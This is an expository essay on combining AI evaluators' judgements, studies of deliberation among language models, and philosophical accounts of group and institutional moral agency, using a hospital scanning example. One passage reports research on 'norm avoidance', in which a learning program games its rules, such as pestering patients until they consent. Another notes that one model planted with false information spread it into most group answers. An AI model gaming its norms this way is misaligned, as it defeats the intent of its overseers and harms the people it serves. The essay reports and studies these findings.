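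In their example, a home assistant knows that somebody has secretly smoked a cigarette and must decide whether to tell another member of the household, perhaps the smoker's partner. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3 and the partner's autonomy, which the information would serve, has a weight of 2, so the smoker's argument defeats the partner's and the assistant keeps the secret. If the smoker had consented, an exception would have disabled the privacy rule. With equal weights, each argument would have defeated the other and the framework would have given no verdict.

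Jiminy uses one ranking of values for everybody and compares whole sets of arguments, while the contractualist framework lets people weigh the same value differently and compares their individual arguments in pairs. The number of people on each side doesn't count, because Scanlon's theory doesn't allow adding up their complaints.

This would make a large difference at the hospital. Suppose scanning would save three patients a year, each with an objection of weight 9 to leaving the software off, while another 40,000 patients each have a privacy objection of weight 3 to turning it on. Under the contractualist framework, the hospital would turn it on because 9 is more than 3, and would do the same if there were 40 million objectors. Adding the weights gives 27 against 120,000, so the hospital would leave it off. Someone who finds it absurd to leave the software off may still feel uneasy about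 a method in which the number of objectors makes no difference.

Jiminy can also handle disputes about facts, such as whether the teenager's use was medical. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues instead recommend entering facts as settled, so that only moral reasons are open to challenge. The hospital would have to find out where the messages go before using their framework.

Comparing a 9 with a 3 requires levels to be comparable between people, as maximin does. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues expect system designers to typically assign the weights or infer them from context, and they warn that people who set their own weights could manipulate the result. Neither paper tests its design on real decisions.

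### Turning judgements into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called a reward, and it gradually comes to favour the actions that bring more reward. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes AJAR, a framework for giving such programs moral feedback, as a forerunner of his own design. AJAR has one judge for each moral value, which assesses whether the program acted ethically by that value. AJAR then turns the judgements into a number and combines it with the reward for the program's main task.

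Suppose a hospital program learns how to alert nurses, and separate judges score its actions out of 10 for safety, privacy and justice. Showing the nurse a patient's whole message scores 9, 3 and 6, and showing only the worrying sentence scores 6 on all three. If the hospital averages the scores, both actions earn 6, so the average favors neither and the program can't learn that the first is bad for privacy. A large enough reward for speed could also offset a very low privacy score.

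The reward also omits the judges' reasons. The program might get the same low reward for reading a message without consent as for sending one to the wrong nurse, so it has to learn from many examples what it did wrong, even though the judges had already identified the mistake.

In π-NoCCHIO, Alcaraz's successor to AJAR and Jiminy, an argumentation program works out whether a norm applies in the current situation, and a separate reinforcement learning program learns its task under that supervision. People can then inspect the reasons a norm applied, even if they can't fully inspect what the second program learned.

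Alcaraz also studies norm avoidance, in which a program learns to game its norms instead of following them as intended. For example, a hospital program that is allowed to read messages only with consent might learn to pester patients until they agree. Listing the exceptions to a norm makes its reasons clearer, but it may also give a learning program more to exploit.

### Discussion before the decision

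An arbiter can use only the arguments that somebody raises. In the hospital's graph, C defeats B only if an evaluator knows that the messages stay on the patient's device and mentions it. Discussion might bring out such facts. Three studies from 2026 tested discussion among language models.

The most encouraging results come from *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026). The researchers put small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google into groups of three. Each model first answered alone, and the group then exchanged short messages for up to ten rounds to reach a consensus. The models estimated the number of disks in a jar from 14 photographs, judged 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, checked 50 records of AI agents' work for sabotage, and forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup.

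On all four tasks, the consensus was more accurate on average than the mean of the same three models' first answers, although the sabotage result covers only the 25 records that contained sabotage. For the jars, the mean squared error on a logarithmic scale fell 16%, from 0.195 to 0.164. Pooling the groups' answers beat pooling the models' independent answers in 19 of the 25 sabotage cases and 31 of the 44 football forecasts. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also tried groups of three copies of one model on the first two tasks, and those groups gained nothing from discussion.

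On three of the four tasks, the best single model was more accurate than the mixed group. But the best model was Google's on two of those tasks and Anthropic's on the third, so an organisation would have had trouble picking the right one in advance. The study used only small models of one generation.

In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked at what happens to the facts during a discussion. They broke 710 moral conflicts from Reddit and 1,044 news stories into short factual statements. Each model received some of the facts and a side to argue for, then revised its view over three rounds after reading the others' views. Most groups consisted of copies of one model.

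After three rounds, between 22% and 72% of the important facts no longer appeared in any group member's answer, depending on the model, the topic and who could read whose messages. The models were told to keep the facts, but some loss is natural when rewriting a view in a single paragraph. Discussion made the loss much worse. On news stories, groups of GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, lost about a fifth of the important facts when each member revised alone and about two-thirds when they all read one another's answers.

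Wan and colleagues then sampled 100 Reddit cases on which human readers almost all agreed and which a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. After discussion, the groups' majority verdict was wrong in 19.2% of them. The researchers attribute these errors to the lost facts, but their evidence is weak. They report no comparison with groups that started with the same partial facts and voted without discussion. And because they kept only cases that the single model got right, the groups could at best match it.

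In a separate test, the researchers gave one group member false information and an opposing view, and the falsehood appeared in 58.9% of the final group answers. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these falsehoods when it could read the original article.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) compared groups of five models with human citizens' assemblies on 12 policy topics. It used 1,980 runs, including 660 without discussion as a baseline. Before and after each run, each model rated statements about the topic and ranked policy options. The main measure was how closely members' agreement about the reasons matched their agreement about the options, so a group could score well even if its members disagreed.

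The models' discussions scored almost as highly as human ones on qualities such as respect and justification, but their reasoning improved less. When the models had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, the main measure of reasoning rose by about 0.03, compared with 0.10 in the human assemblies. It rose most on a question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia, and fell on contested topics such as begging in Uppsala, Sweden.

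The models' views were also much more alike than people's. The average distance between members' survey answers began at about 6.5 for models and 18.8 for people. Part of this gap comes from the design, because nine of the eleven set-ups used five copies of one model with randomness turned off. But groups that mixed models from different companies reached only about 9.5. In a pilot of 60 runs, Flechtner gave the models contrasting value profiles based on real participants. This raised the starting distance to 27.7, above the human level, but the main measure didn't improve.

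### Why the studies disagree

The three studies differ in several ways at once:

| | Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues | Wan and colleagues | Flechtner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | estimates, reviews and forecasts | moral conflicts and news disputes | public policy |
| Starting information | the same for everyone | different facts and assigned sides | the same for everyone |
| Usual group | three companies' models | copies of one model | copies of one model |
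| Measure | accuracy | surviving facts | fit between reasons and preferences |

Differences between the tasks explain much of the difference in results. A group estimating a number of disks can get closer to the right answer even if its members forget most of what they said. A moral judgement can depend on a single detail, such as whether a patient consented, and a summary that omits it may reverse the verdict. Flechtner's policy questions have no agreed answer, so discussion can't improve the group's answers by correcting errors as it can with the disk count.

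But the mix of models probably matters too. In Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues' study, copies of the same model gained nothing. In Wan and colleagues' study, groups that mixed models from different companies kept 60% of the important facts about news stories, compared with 36% for groups of different OpenAI models. None of the studies ran the same groups on both kinds of task, so we can't tell from them how much of the difference comes from the task and how much from the group.

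The hospital could get some of the benefit of discussion without losing facts by keeping a written list of arguments. Evaluators would add to the list as they talked, and could remove an argument only by answering it. Wan and colleagues suggest something similar, a shared ledger of evidence, but haven't tested it.

### Who sets the priorities

There is a good case that an arbiter solves the aggregation problem. The impossibility theorems apply to rules whose only input is the evaluators' verdicts or scores. An arbiter also knows the reasons, so it can treat two cases with the same three refusals differently if the objections have a good answer in only one. Many disputes may disappear once everyone knows where the messages go. The hospital can also publish its priorities before it knows which vendor they will favour, and then check that the arbiter follows them.

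The objection to an arbiter is that it leaves the hardest part of the problem to whoever sets the priorities. Even if the evaluators all accept that scanning catches emergencies and that patients never agreed to it, the decision still depends on the rules in Dennis and Fisher's arbiter, the ranking of values in Jiminy, or the weights in the contractualist framework. If one manager writes the ranking, that manager's view settles every conflict between values. If patients, staff and the board each rank the values, the hospital has to combine their rankings first, and majority voting can produce a cycle, as it did when the evaluators ranked the options for scanning. Liao and colleagues recognise this difficulty and suggest that choosing the ranking may need another layer of argument, and that social choice theory may help to treat the stakeholders fairly.

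The first answer is right about disputes over facts, and the second about conflicts between values. A hospital can estimate how much an arbiter would help by counting how many of its past refusals a new fact would have overturned. For the other refusals, it still needs a fair way to choose its priorities.

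## When an institution counts as an agent

So far, "the hospital finds the software private" has only meant that some procedure returned that answer. Whether the hospital itself holds that view and acts on it depends on what an agent is.

Philosophers usually require an agent to represent its surroundings, to have aims, and to act on those aims based on what it represents. A robot that carries blood samples around a hospital does this in a small way. Its map shows which corridors are open, its task is to reach the laboratory, and it takes another route when a trolley blocks the usual one. An agent also needs some consistency. If the map showed the same door as both open and locked, the robot would plan routes it couldn't follow. People can manage with a few contradictory beliefs, but not with many about things they have to act on.

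Three evaluators and a voting rule don't meet these conditions on their own, because the rule only turns individual verdicts into a collective one. For the hospital to represent the software as private, the collective verdict has to remain in place after the meeting, reach the people who sign contracts, and change if an audit finds a leak. For the hospital to have aims, something has to connect its verdicts on different proposals, such as a standing policy of protecting patients. Staff also have to switch the software on or leave it off because of the verdict. Many hospitals have all this in their minutes, policies and job descriptions, but a panel of strangers who vote once online and then disband doesn't, even if it uses the same rule.

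### French's decision structure

In *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979), the American philosopher Peter French gave an influential account of how members' acts become an organisation's acts. He argued that every corporation has an internal decision structure with two parts: an organisation chart, which shows who may decide what and who reports to whom, and recognition rules, which determine when a decision counts as the corporation's own. Some of these rules are procedural, such as a requirement for a board vote, and others require the decision to fit the corporation's policies.

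French's example is an oil company whose executives vote to join a uranium cartel. One of them may vote yes because of a bribe. But if the vote follows the rules and fits company policy, the company has joined the cartel, and its reason is profit, whatever the executives' own reasons were. Similarly, a technician's installation of the scanning software counts as the hospital's act once the board has approved it, but not if the technician acts without permission.

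This explains when an act belongs to the hospital, but not why we should think the hospital has a view of its own. If a hospital's rules counted a coin toss as its decision on every proposal, it would make decisions without judging anything. French's requirement that decisions fit company policy helps, since coin tosses would soon violate any stable policy, but it doesn't explain how a group with many members can keep to such a policy.

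### List and Pettit's argument

List and Pettit address this problem in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A group that acts over time has to keep its judgements consistent, because it acts on its earlier judgements as well as its latest one.
2. Majority voting on each question can't guarantee consistency.
3. So the group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject.
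4. So the group's view on a question isn't simply a function of its members' views on that question.

Suppose a hospital board of seven considers the scanning software over four months. Its policy is still to permit the software if and only if it is safe, private and fair.

| | March: safe? | April: private? | May: fair? | June: permit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | no | yes | yes | no |
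| Two other members | yes | no | yes | no |
| Two more members | yes | yes | no | no |
| The chair | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Votes in favour | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

After the March vote, the board tells its doctors that the software is safe. In April it signs a data agreement with the vendor, and in May it assures a patients' group that the software treats second-language speakers fairly. In June, six of the seven members want to refuse.

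If the board refuses and keeps its earlier findings, it is saying both that the software meets every requirement of the policy and that the policy forbids it. It could permit the software instead, but six of its seven members reject that view. Or it could withdraw the March finding and call the software unsafe, which five members think is false. Any consistent set of answers goes against a majority on at least one question, and the impossibility theorems rule out any other way of counting that is always consistent and treats all members and all propositions alike.

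List and Pettit hold that the board's attitudes supervene on the members' attitudes taken together, so the board's attitudes can't differ unless something about the members differs too. O'Madagain (2012), in *Group Agents*, explains this with dots on a page that form a shape. The dots determine the shape, but the shape isn't identical to them, since other dots could form the same one.

Taking the attitudes together matters because the votes on a question do not always settle the board's answer to it. Suppose the same six members all thought the software unsafe and had no other complaint. The June vote would still be six to one against, but the March vote would go the other way, and a board that stuck to its earlier findings would refuse the software instead of permitting it.

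### Reasoning instead of counting

The board could stay consistent by treating its earlier answers as binding, but it would then have to permit the software in June. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, explains why Pettit finds this too rigid. When people notice that their beliefs imply something they can't accept, it is often sensible to give up one of those beliefs. Six votes against the software in June may be a sign that the board made a mistake in March, which it couldn't correct without reopening the March finding.

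Pettit therefore distinguishes being rational from reasoning. The delivery robot is rational if its design keeps its map consistent. A reasoning agent can also ask whether its own judgements are consistent and try to correct them if they aren't.

Pettit thinks a group can reason by taking straw votes. In June, the secretary would point out that the board's provisional answers contradict one another. The board would then vote on how to restore consistency, either by permitting the software or by withdrawing one of the three findings. If the members who doubted the software's safety had new test results, the others might agree to withdraw the March finding. If nobody could back up any of the objections, they might permit the software. With four options, the vote could still produce a cycle, but the members would at least be voting on how their judgements fit together.

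Pettit's *Five elements of group agency* (2023) adds conditions on how the members relate to the group. A group agent acts flexibly, as its goals require. Its members knowingly, though not necessarily willingly, follow the guidance of an authorised spokesperson or of a voice that they construct together. This allows the group to make commitments and honour them. A board that signed a data agreement in April and ignored it in June would fail this last condition, even if it had counted its votes carefully.

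### Do real boards work like this?

Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, compared List and Pettit's conditions with how the International Accounting Standards Board works. The board writes accounting rules used in more than a hundred countries. They drew on interviews with 21 people, 14 of whom had worked for the board or its predecessor, and found violations of all four of the impossibility theorem's conditions.

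Universal domain requires a procedure to handle any combination of consistent views. But two people had picked all fourteen members of the first board, largely for being like-minded, and like-minded groups may never face the dilemma. Suppose the hospital's board members can stand in a line so that, on every question, everyone who answers yes is on one side of everyone who answers no. With an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose answers are consistent. The seven members in the table can't line up like this, because the three pairs who object to safety, privacy and fairness would each have to stand at one of the line's two ends.

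The accounting board also contradicted itself. It withdrew a draft rule whose definition of a liability conflicted with its own official definitions, but kept a very similar definition in another rule. Its members also had unequal influence. Some dominated discussions because they had forceful personalities or were native English speakers, and some wrote text for the technical staff who were supposed to draft the rules independently.

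Systematicity failed for political reasons. In 1995 the board's predecessor had three years to produce core rules or lose the chance of endorsement by the international body of stock-market regulators. It copied an American rule on financial instruments almost word for word, with little debate about its content. Members wanted their organisation to survive, so their opinions of the individual provisions hardly mattered.

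Alexander and Morley read List and Pettit as saying that a failure of systematicity is the sign of a group that we can't explain through its members. But the accounting board's failures all have ordinary explanations in what its members believed, wanted and feared. Alexander and Morley accept that irreducible group agents are possible, but think those who defend the idea must now show that any exist.

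List and Pettit have a good reply to part of this. No group can meet all four conditions, so we should expect a real board to violate some of them. Their argument requires only that a board sometimes faces votes like those in June and has reason to stay consistent. Alexander and Morley agree that it is reasonable to ask a group to be consistent.

But Alexander and Morley are right that irreducibility doesn't follow. The table and the board's procedure are both facts about the members, and together they completely explain the hospital board's decision, even though it isn't a function of the June votes alone. The hospital could still be an agent. Alexander and Morley also say that groups we can explain through their members may be group agents "equally deserving of the name".

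### Who adopts the procedure?

Townsend raises a different problem, which is how a group agent could begin. If the board becomes an agent by deciding to reason as a group, it seems the board must already be an agent to make that decision.

Even the pressure to be consistent seems to apply only to agents. In Townsend's example, a television station asks three viewers about replacing one of two programmes with Olympic diving. One majority wants the diving, another opposes dropping the first programme, and a third opposes dropping the second. Nobody is being irrational, because no viewer holds all three views. The hospital's majorities also had different members, so it is unclear why its board should be embarrassed.

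Pettit answers that the board members have a joint intention, which the viewers lack. Each member intends that they run the hospital together and intends to do their own part. Each forms these intentions because they believe the others have formed similar ones, and they are all aware of this. These are attitudes of individuals, so they don't presuppose a group mind. But they give each member a reason to care about contradictory findings, which get in the way of what the members are trying to do together. The members can then act jointly to set goals, agree on a procedure and choose who will carry out the decisions.

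Townsend accepts that joint intention may explain the pressure, but doubts that people can jointly intend the result. In his view, a member who thinks and acts for the group stops acting as an independent agent and becomes part of the group's machinery, which isn't a role anyone can intend to perform. This seems too strong. When Justice Kennedy voted for a new trial based on a finding he disagreed with, he knew what he was doing and chose to do it. A board member who loses a vote and then helps carry out the decision is in the same position.

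Boards also often inherit their procedures from founders or legislators, so they don't have to create themselves. Townsend suggests that recognition by outsiders may be part of the explanation too. If regulators and vendors hold the hospital to its April agreement, its board members have a reason to make their later decisions consistent with it.

O'Madagain finds a similar regress in choosing the order in which a group answers its questions. The group needs an argument for one order over another, but it also has to consider that argument's premises in some order. Letting experts choose the order raises the same problem, because the group first has to decide who the experts are, and non-experts are often bad at recognising them. O'Madagain replies that individual reasoning also has to start somewhere without further reasons. A board can start with a poor procedure that it never chose, as long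 as it can improve that procedure later.

His more serious objection is that List and Pettit haven't shown that the group's attitudes are really beliefs and desires. An aggregate of beliefs needn't itself be a belief, just as a pile of chairs isn't a chair. He also doubts that a group can desire anything without consciousness, which List and Pettit agree groups lack. We can say that the ghosts in Pac-Man want to catch the player without thinking that the pixels have desires.

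A functionalist, who defines mental states by what they do, can answer the point about chairs. On this view, the April finding is a belief if staff rely on it when they sign contracts and the board withdraws it after learning of a leak. Its effects on what the hospital does, rather than the vote count, might make it a belief. People who think desire requires feeling will not accept this answer, and no theorem about voting can settle the disagreement.

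### Members acting through their roles

Some philosophers think that institutional action is just joint action by individuals. Kirk Ludwig, in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017), analyses statements about institutions as statements about what people do in roles that they and others accept. On his account, when a hospital signs a contract, a director signs it, and her signature counts as the hospital's because the relevant people treat her as its proxy.

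Seumas Miller describes an organisation as layers of joint action. The evaluators act jointly to produce a report, the board members to vote on it, and the technicians to install the software. He calls voting a joint institutional mechanism, in which people agree beforehand to let the outcome settle what they will do. If the seven-member board permits the software in June, we don't need to suppose that an eighth party believes the software is permissible. Six members think it isn't, and all seven go ahead because they have agreed to follow the procedure.

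List and Pettit can accept all these facts, since they also think a group acts only through its members. They would point out that a vendor who knew six of the seven members opposed the software would expect a refusal and be wrong. The individualist can answer that the vendor overlooked the members' commitment to their procedure. Once the vendor considers that commitment, both accounts lead to the same prediction.

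The group account is easier to use when the membership changes. If all seven members retire by the autumn, the data agreement still binds the hospital, and the new board has to fit its decisions around findings that none of its members made. An individualist can explain this through the roles the new members have taken on, but the explanation becomes long. This convenience is a good practical reason to talk about what the hospital thinks, but it is weaker evidence that the hospital is an agent in addition to its members.

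### A causal test

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as an agent if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating it as a single decision-maker that rationally pursues a goal.

The test compares a detailed causal model, which includes every member, with a simpler one in which the group makes a single decision. The simpler model is a valid abstraction if intervening on the detailed model and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying first and then making the corresponding intervention. In the simpler model, the group is an agent with a given goal if its policy is rational for that goal in every context. A policy usually counts as rational if it is a best response, meaning that no other policy would serve the goal better on average, given how everything else behaves.

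This definition would be too broad on its own, because anything, even a stone, maximises a goal that gives every outcome the same value. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent non-trivial only if it behaves differently in at least two contexts.

A learning program can have two parts, an actor and a critic. The actor chooses actions that the critic is expected to score highly, and the critic tries only to predict rewards accurately. Neither part aims to maximise the reward, but in a simple one-step case the two together provably behave exactly like one agent that does.

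They also simulated five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens who vote on how much their country should pollute. The simpler model treats each country as an agent with the utility function

U = A*q* − B*q*² − D*Q*²,

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the total for all five countries, and A, B and D describe the country's preferences. Such a country does best by choosing *q* = A/(2B) − (D/B)*Q*, so it pollutes less when the total is higher. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and compared the simpler model's predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same:

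| How each country votes | Error when treated as an agent | Error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total utility, with payments that reward honesty | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| Randomly chosen dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 |

The top row is mainly a check on the method, because a country that maximises its citizens' total utility is an agent of this kind by construction. The median vote is more informative, since nothing guaranteed that it would fit. Under random dictatorship, the country has no stable goals, even though each dictator has clear ones, and treating it as an agent did worse than the baseline. These results come from one simulation in which the citizens' utility functions had the same simple form, so they don't show that real countries would pass the same test.

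Jørgensen and colleagues also prove, under some technical conditions, that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if none of its parts ever adapts its policy to the context. Suppose the hospital's evaluators are three programs with fixed cut-offs, and it approves a proposal only if all three do. Their verdicts vary from proposal to proposal, but they would apply the same cut-offs even if refusals started to cause many more deaths. This panel isn't an agent by the causal test, even if its findings are consistent. A panel of human evaluators could pass the test under the same unanimity rule, because they might become less strict when they saw what their refusals were doing to patients.

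A board that revises its own voting rule could count as an agent even if its evaluators were fixed programs. In the earlier example of three evaluators who judge the same question, with half of all proposals sound, unanimity does less harm than majority voting only if a wrong approval is more than 2.5 times as bad as a wrong refusal. Suppose a wrong approval is four times as bad at first, but only twice as bad once the hospital finds a way to switch off faulty software within an hour. A board that wants to minimise harm would start with unanimity and then change to majority voting. If it kept adjusting its rule in this way, we could predict its policy by treating it as an agent with that goal.

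Revising its rules isn't enough to make an institution an agent. A board that changed them at random would be no more predictable than the random dictators. If it changed them whenever its director wanted a particular vendor approved, it might pass the test only because the director is an agent. Pettit calls recognizing such a group agent redundant, because we can already say everything about it by talking about the individual in charge. A hospital could check for this by replacing its director and seeing whether its goals change.

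## Whether an institution can be a moral agent

The robot that carries blood samples around the hospital may be an agent, but nobody would blame it for taking the lift that a patient urgently needed, because it can't consider whether the patient's need matters more than its errand. Even if the hospital is also an agent, we need a further argument to show that anyone can reasonably blame the hospital itself when a message about chest pain goes unread.

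### Pettit's three conditions

In "Responsibility Incorporated" (2007), Philip Pettit sets out three conditions that an agent must meet to be fit to bear responsibility:

- Choice: the agent faces a morally significant choice, in which the options can be better or worse, or right or wrong.
- Judgement: the agent can judge the value of those options, which includes having access to the evidence it needs.
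- Control: the agent can act on its judgement.

An agent that completely lacks the ability to judge or to act on its judgement is exempt from blame, as a toddler is, while one that partly lacks it may have an excuse.

The board of seven found the scanning software safe, private and fair in three separate months, then had to decide in June whether to permit it. The board faced a morally significant choice, because refusing would leave some emergencies waiting until Monday and approving would let a program read patients' messages to their doctors.

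On Pettit's account, a group can meet even the judgement condition, which looks harder because a hospital has no conscience. He argues that a group can form a judgement on any proposition its members can put on the agenda, including a moral one. The hospital's board formed a moral judgement in May, when it voted on fairness. The board's moral judgements can also differ from those of most of its members, as they would if it stuck to its three findings in June.

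The board needs evidence too. *Group Responsibility* (List 2019) uses a variant of Pettit's conditions that requires the relevant information or at least reasonable access to it. The board has an excuse for wrongly finding the software fair if the vendor hid the error rates for second-language messages, but not if the vendor would have supplied them on request and the board never asked.

The hospital meets the control condition only if the board's judgements affect what it does. Suppose the board refuses the software, but the technicians switch it on anyway because the director has already signed the contract. The board may have an excuse if this happens once, but if it happens every time, the hospital isn't acting on its moral judgements, even if it records them.

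A board shouldn't be able to escape responsibility by keeping moral questions off its agenda and discussing only cost and legal risk, because Pettit's condition concerns what an agent is able to judge, and the board could change its agenda. We likewise don't excuse people's cruelty just because they never stopped to think about it.

A voting rule by itself fails all three conditions. Majority rule has no options to choose between, since two approvals out of three always produce an approval. It makes no judgement about the software, since the same votes would produce the same result whatever the evaluators were voting on. And its result has no effect until somebody acts on it.

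List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, makes a similar point about a chess computer, which is much more complex than a voting rule. We can describe the computer as choosing the move that best serves its goal, or as a fixed function from each position to the next. The second description explains its moves equally well and is arguably simpler, so List thinks crediting the computer with real choices would be an over-interpretation.

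List accepts that institutions can be responsible but rejects the argument that they must be, because otherwise some harms would leave nobody fully responsible, which would seem unacceptable. Suppose pedestrians happen to converge on a town centre in a way nobody could have foreseen, and several get hurt in the crush. Everyone behaved reasonably, and wanting somebody to blame doesn't make the crowd a responsible agent. Anyone who wants to hold the hospital responsible therefore has to show that it meets the conditions.

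### Erskine, Hess and Collins

The international relations scholar Toni Erskine has long argued that some institutions can be moral agents. In *AI and the future of IR*, Erskine (2024) defines moral agents as those that can deliberate, understand and reflect on their actions and the likely results, evaluate their reasons, and act on that basis. Being human isn't sufficient, since very young children don't qualify, and Erskine argues that it isn't necessary either.

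Her argument draws on the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who points out that human beings have incomplete knowledge, reason patchily, depend on others and are often conflicted. We still count as moral agents, so the threshold must be modest. It would be unfair to exclude the hospital because its board is slow, forgetful and divided, since most people have the same limitations.

In earlier work, Erskine listed what an institution needs to qualify as a moral agent: an identity that doesn't depend on who its current members are, a structure for making decisions, continuity over time and a conception of itself as a unit. A hospital with a charter and a board has all of these, while the people in its waiting room have none, even if they all want the same thing.

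Erskine also points out that scholars of international relations routinely describe states as agents with interests and sophisticated ways of making decisions, but most have not asked what this implies about duty and blame. Similarly, a vendor who relies on "the hospital decided" when signing a contract can't easily deny that the hospital is an agent when it breaks the contract. But the vendor could also be consistent by treating all such talk as shorthand, so this appeal to consistency won't persuade anyone who already does.

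The philosopher Kendy Hess relies less on formal decisions. She argues, in a passage quoted in *Do group agents have free will?* (List, 2023), that a corporation can come to believe and want things through the combined work of many people, none of whom is in a position to see the resulting commitments. Suppose the hospital's portal puts short messages first, its managers reward nurses for the number of messages they close, and its interpreters work only in the mornings. The hospital then reliably serves patients who write brief, fluent English before everyone else. Nobody voted for this pattern or wants it, but it is a better guide to what will happen to the next message than any employee's opinions are.

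Hess argues in *The free will of corporations* (2014) that corporations act from their own "actional springs", meaning roughly that the sources of their actions are their own. She thinks that this, together with their ability to respond to reasons, makes them free and morally responsible.

The portal example is better evidence that the hospital is an agent than that it is a moral agent. If nobody has noticed the pattern, it is not a judgement that fluent writers matter more. The hospital can fairly be blamed for the pattern if it has a way to notice and correct it, such as a yearly audit of waiting times by language, and neglects to use it.

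Many defenders of institutional moral agency compare institutions to complicated robots, which have beliefs and aims because of how their parts work together. We don't blame robots, so the comparison seems to count against blaming institutions, a problem that Stephanie Collins thinks these defenders have overlooked. In "I, Volkswagen" (2022), she argues that we don't blame robots because they lack moral self-awareness, roughly the awareness of oneself as an agent capable of doing right and wrong.

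Institutions seem to lack self-awareness too, but Collins says that they can have it through their members, who are parts of the institution and not just its operators. Under certain conditions, the institution's self-awareness can occur in a member. When a hospital board member thinks, "We approved this, and it was wrong", the hospital is aware of its own wrongdoing. Her account therefore depends on who or what the hospital's members are, whereas Erskine and Hess put more weight on how the hospital works.

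### The claim that only people act

Manuel Velasquez, a philosopher of business ethics, is among the best-known opponents of corporate moral agency. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises his argument as the claim that actions always originate in an organisation's members, even though the organisation may shape their intentions. David Rönnegard similarly argues in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015) that corporations can't form their own intentions, so moral blame belongs to people.

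On this view, to say that the hospital permits the software is just to say that seven people voted, a secretary wrote down the result, a director signed a contract and a technician installed a program. Once we have judged what each of them did, there is no further act to judge. The view also has moral appeal. Fourie cites H. D. Lewis, who argued shortly after the Second World War that respect for individuals requires us to recognise that only individuals act and answer for their actions. If we blame "the hospital", a director who ignored a warning may escape blame.

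The argument about where actions begin isn't decisive. A surgeon's cut starts with cells in her brain, but we still call it her action because her intention controls what the cells and muscles do. An individualist can answer that muscles don't have intentions of their own, whereas a technician can refuse to install the software. That difference is important, but if one technician refuses, the hospital can send another, and if the board withdraws its approval, none of them will install it.

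Velasquez later added a stronger argument: people have intrinsic intentionality, because beliefs and purposes literally exist in their conscious minds, while groups have only "as-if" intentionality. We may say that a hospital wants something because it behaves a little like a person who does, or the law may require us to treat it as though it did. Neither the resemblance nor the legal requirement gives the hospital a real intention.

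List replies that social scientists can't adequately explain the behaviour of firms and states without treating them as agents, and that if a science can't do without some property, we have provisional grounds to believe that the property is real. Physicists justify believing in electromagnetic fields, which nobody can observe directly, in the same way.

Both steps are open to dispute. Lars Moen argues that we can't explain strategic behaviour within a group without looking at its members. If the safety evaluator lies about privacy to get the software refused, the evaluator's motive explains the refusal better than "the hospital believes the software isn't private" does. List accepts that some explanations have to mention the members but denies that all do. Philosophers who regard scientific theories as tools for prediction, not as descriptions of what exists, will not be convinced by the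 second step.

Even if the argument succeeds, Velasquez can reply that it shows only that the hospital has states that work like intentions, which is what he means by "as-if" intentions. He thinks a real intention needs a conscious mind, so the disagreement is about whether intention requires consciousness.

### Guilt without feeling

Amy Sepinwall argues that an agent must be capable of emotion to deserve blame. Part of the point of blaming someone for doing wrong is to make them feel guilty. A corporation can't feel anything, so blaming the corporation itself can't have this effect.

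In "Phenomenal consciousness, collective mentality, and collective moral responsibility" (2017), Matthew Baddorf argues that anything without phenomenal consciousness has no mind. Phenomenal consciousness means having experiences, such as pain or the taste of coffee. He also argues that a group without it can't be accountable, and he treats accountability as one important form of moral responsibility among several.

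Gunnar Björnsson and Hess reply in "Corporate Crocodile Tears?" (2017). They accept for the sake of argument that a moral agent must be capable of attitudes like guilt and indignation, but they argue that a corporation can have states that play the same role. Guilt involves recognising that one has done wrong, continuing to pay attention to it, and becoming disposed to admit it, repair it and avoid repeating it. They argue that an institution can do all this without feeling any pain.

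The hospital can easily act as if it felt guilty. Suppose a man has a heart attack over a weekend because the software ranked his message as routine. The board publishes a report, apologises to his family, pays compensation and changes how it tests software. But it might do the same because its insurer requires it, which would be more like managing its costs than feeling guilty.

We can tell whether a hospital has something like guilt or only wants to avoid penalties by looking at what it does when no penalty is likely. Suppose an internal audit finds a missed emergency that no patient, journalist or regulator will ever discover. If the hospital tells the family and changes its procedures anyway, and would still do so if this cost more, it is responding to the wrong rather than to the threat of a penalty. That is good evidence that it has a state that functions like guilt. Many real institutions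 would fail this test.

Whether such a state is enough depends on why feeling is supposed to matter. One possibility is that people need feelings to understand moral reasons. Somebody who has never felt fear or grief may not grasp what a missed emergency means to a family. The hospital can plausibly meet this requirement, since its staff have these feelings and can share what they understand with the board. An institution could use that understanding much as it uses their knowledge of medicine.

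Another reason is that wrongdoers may deserve to feel bad. Björnsson and Hess's reply doesn't help here, because a state without feeling can't give a wrongdoer the experience it deserves. Collins's account might, since a board member can feel guilty on the hospital's behalf. But it is hard to tell whether that guilt is the hospital's or only the member's own, especially if she joined the board after the mistake.

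So functional guilt is enough if responsibility means being able to recognise a wrong, answer for it and change, but not if it also means deserving to suffer. List similarly thinks group agents can be moral agents but not moral patients, meaning they can owe us things without their own welfare mattering for its own sake. He admits that somebody who defines agency as requiring consciousness is unlikely to accept his analysis.

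Erskine thinks an institution can be a different kind of moral agent from a human being, with its own capacities and limitations, so it is a mistake to defend its agency by showing how closely it resembles a person. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, who wrote that "states are people too", later worried that a state without a collective consciousness would be only an impoverished kind of person. On Erskine's view this worry is unnecessary, because a state can be a moral agent without being a person.

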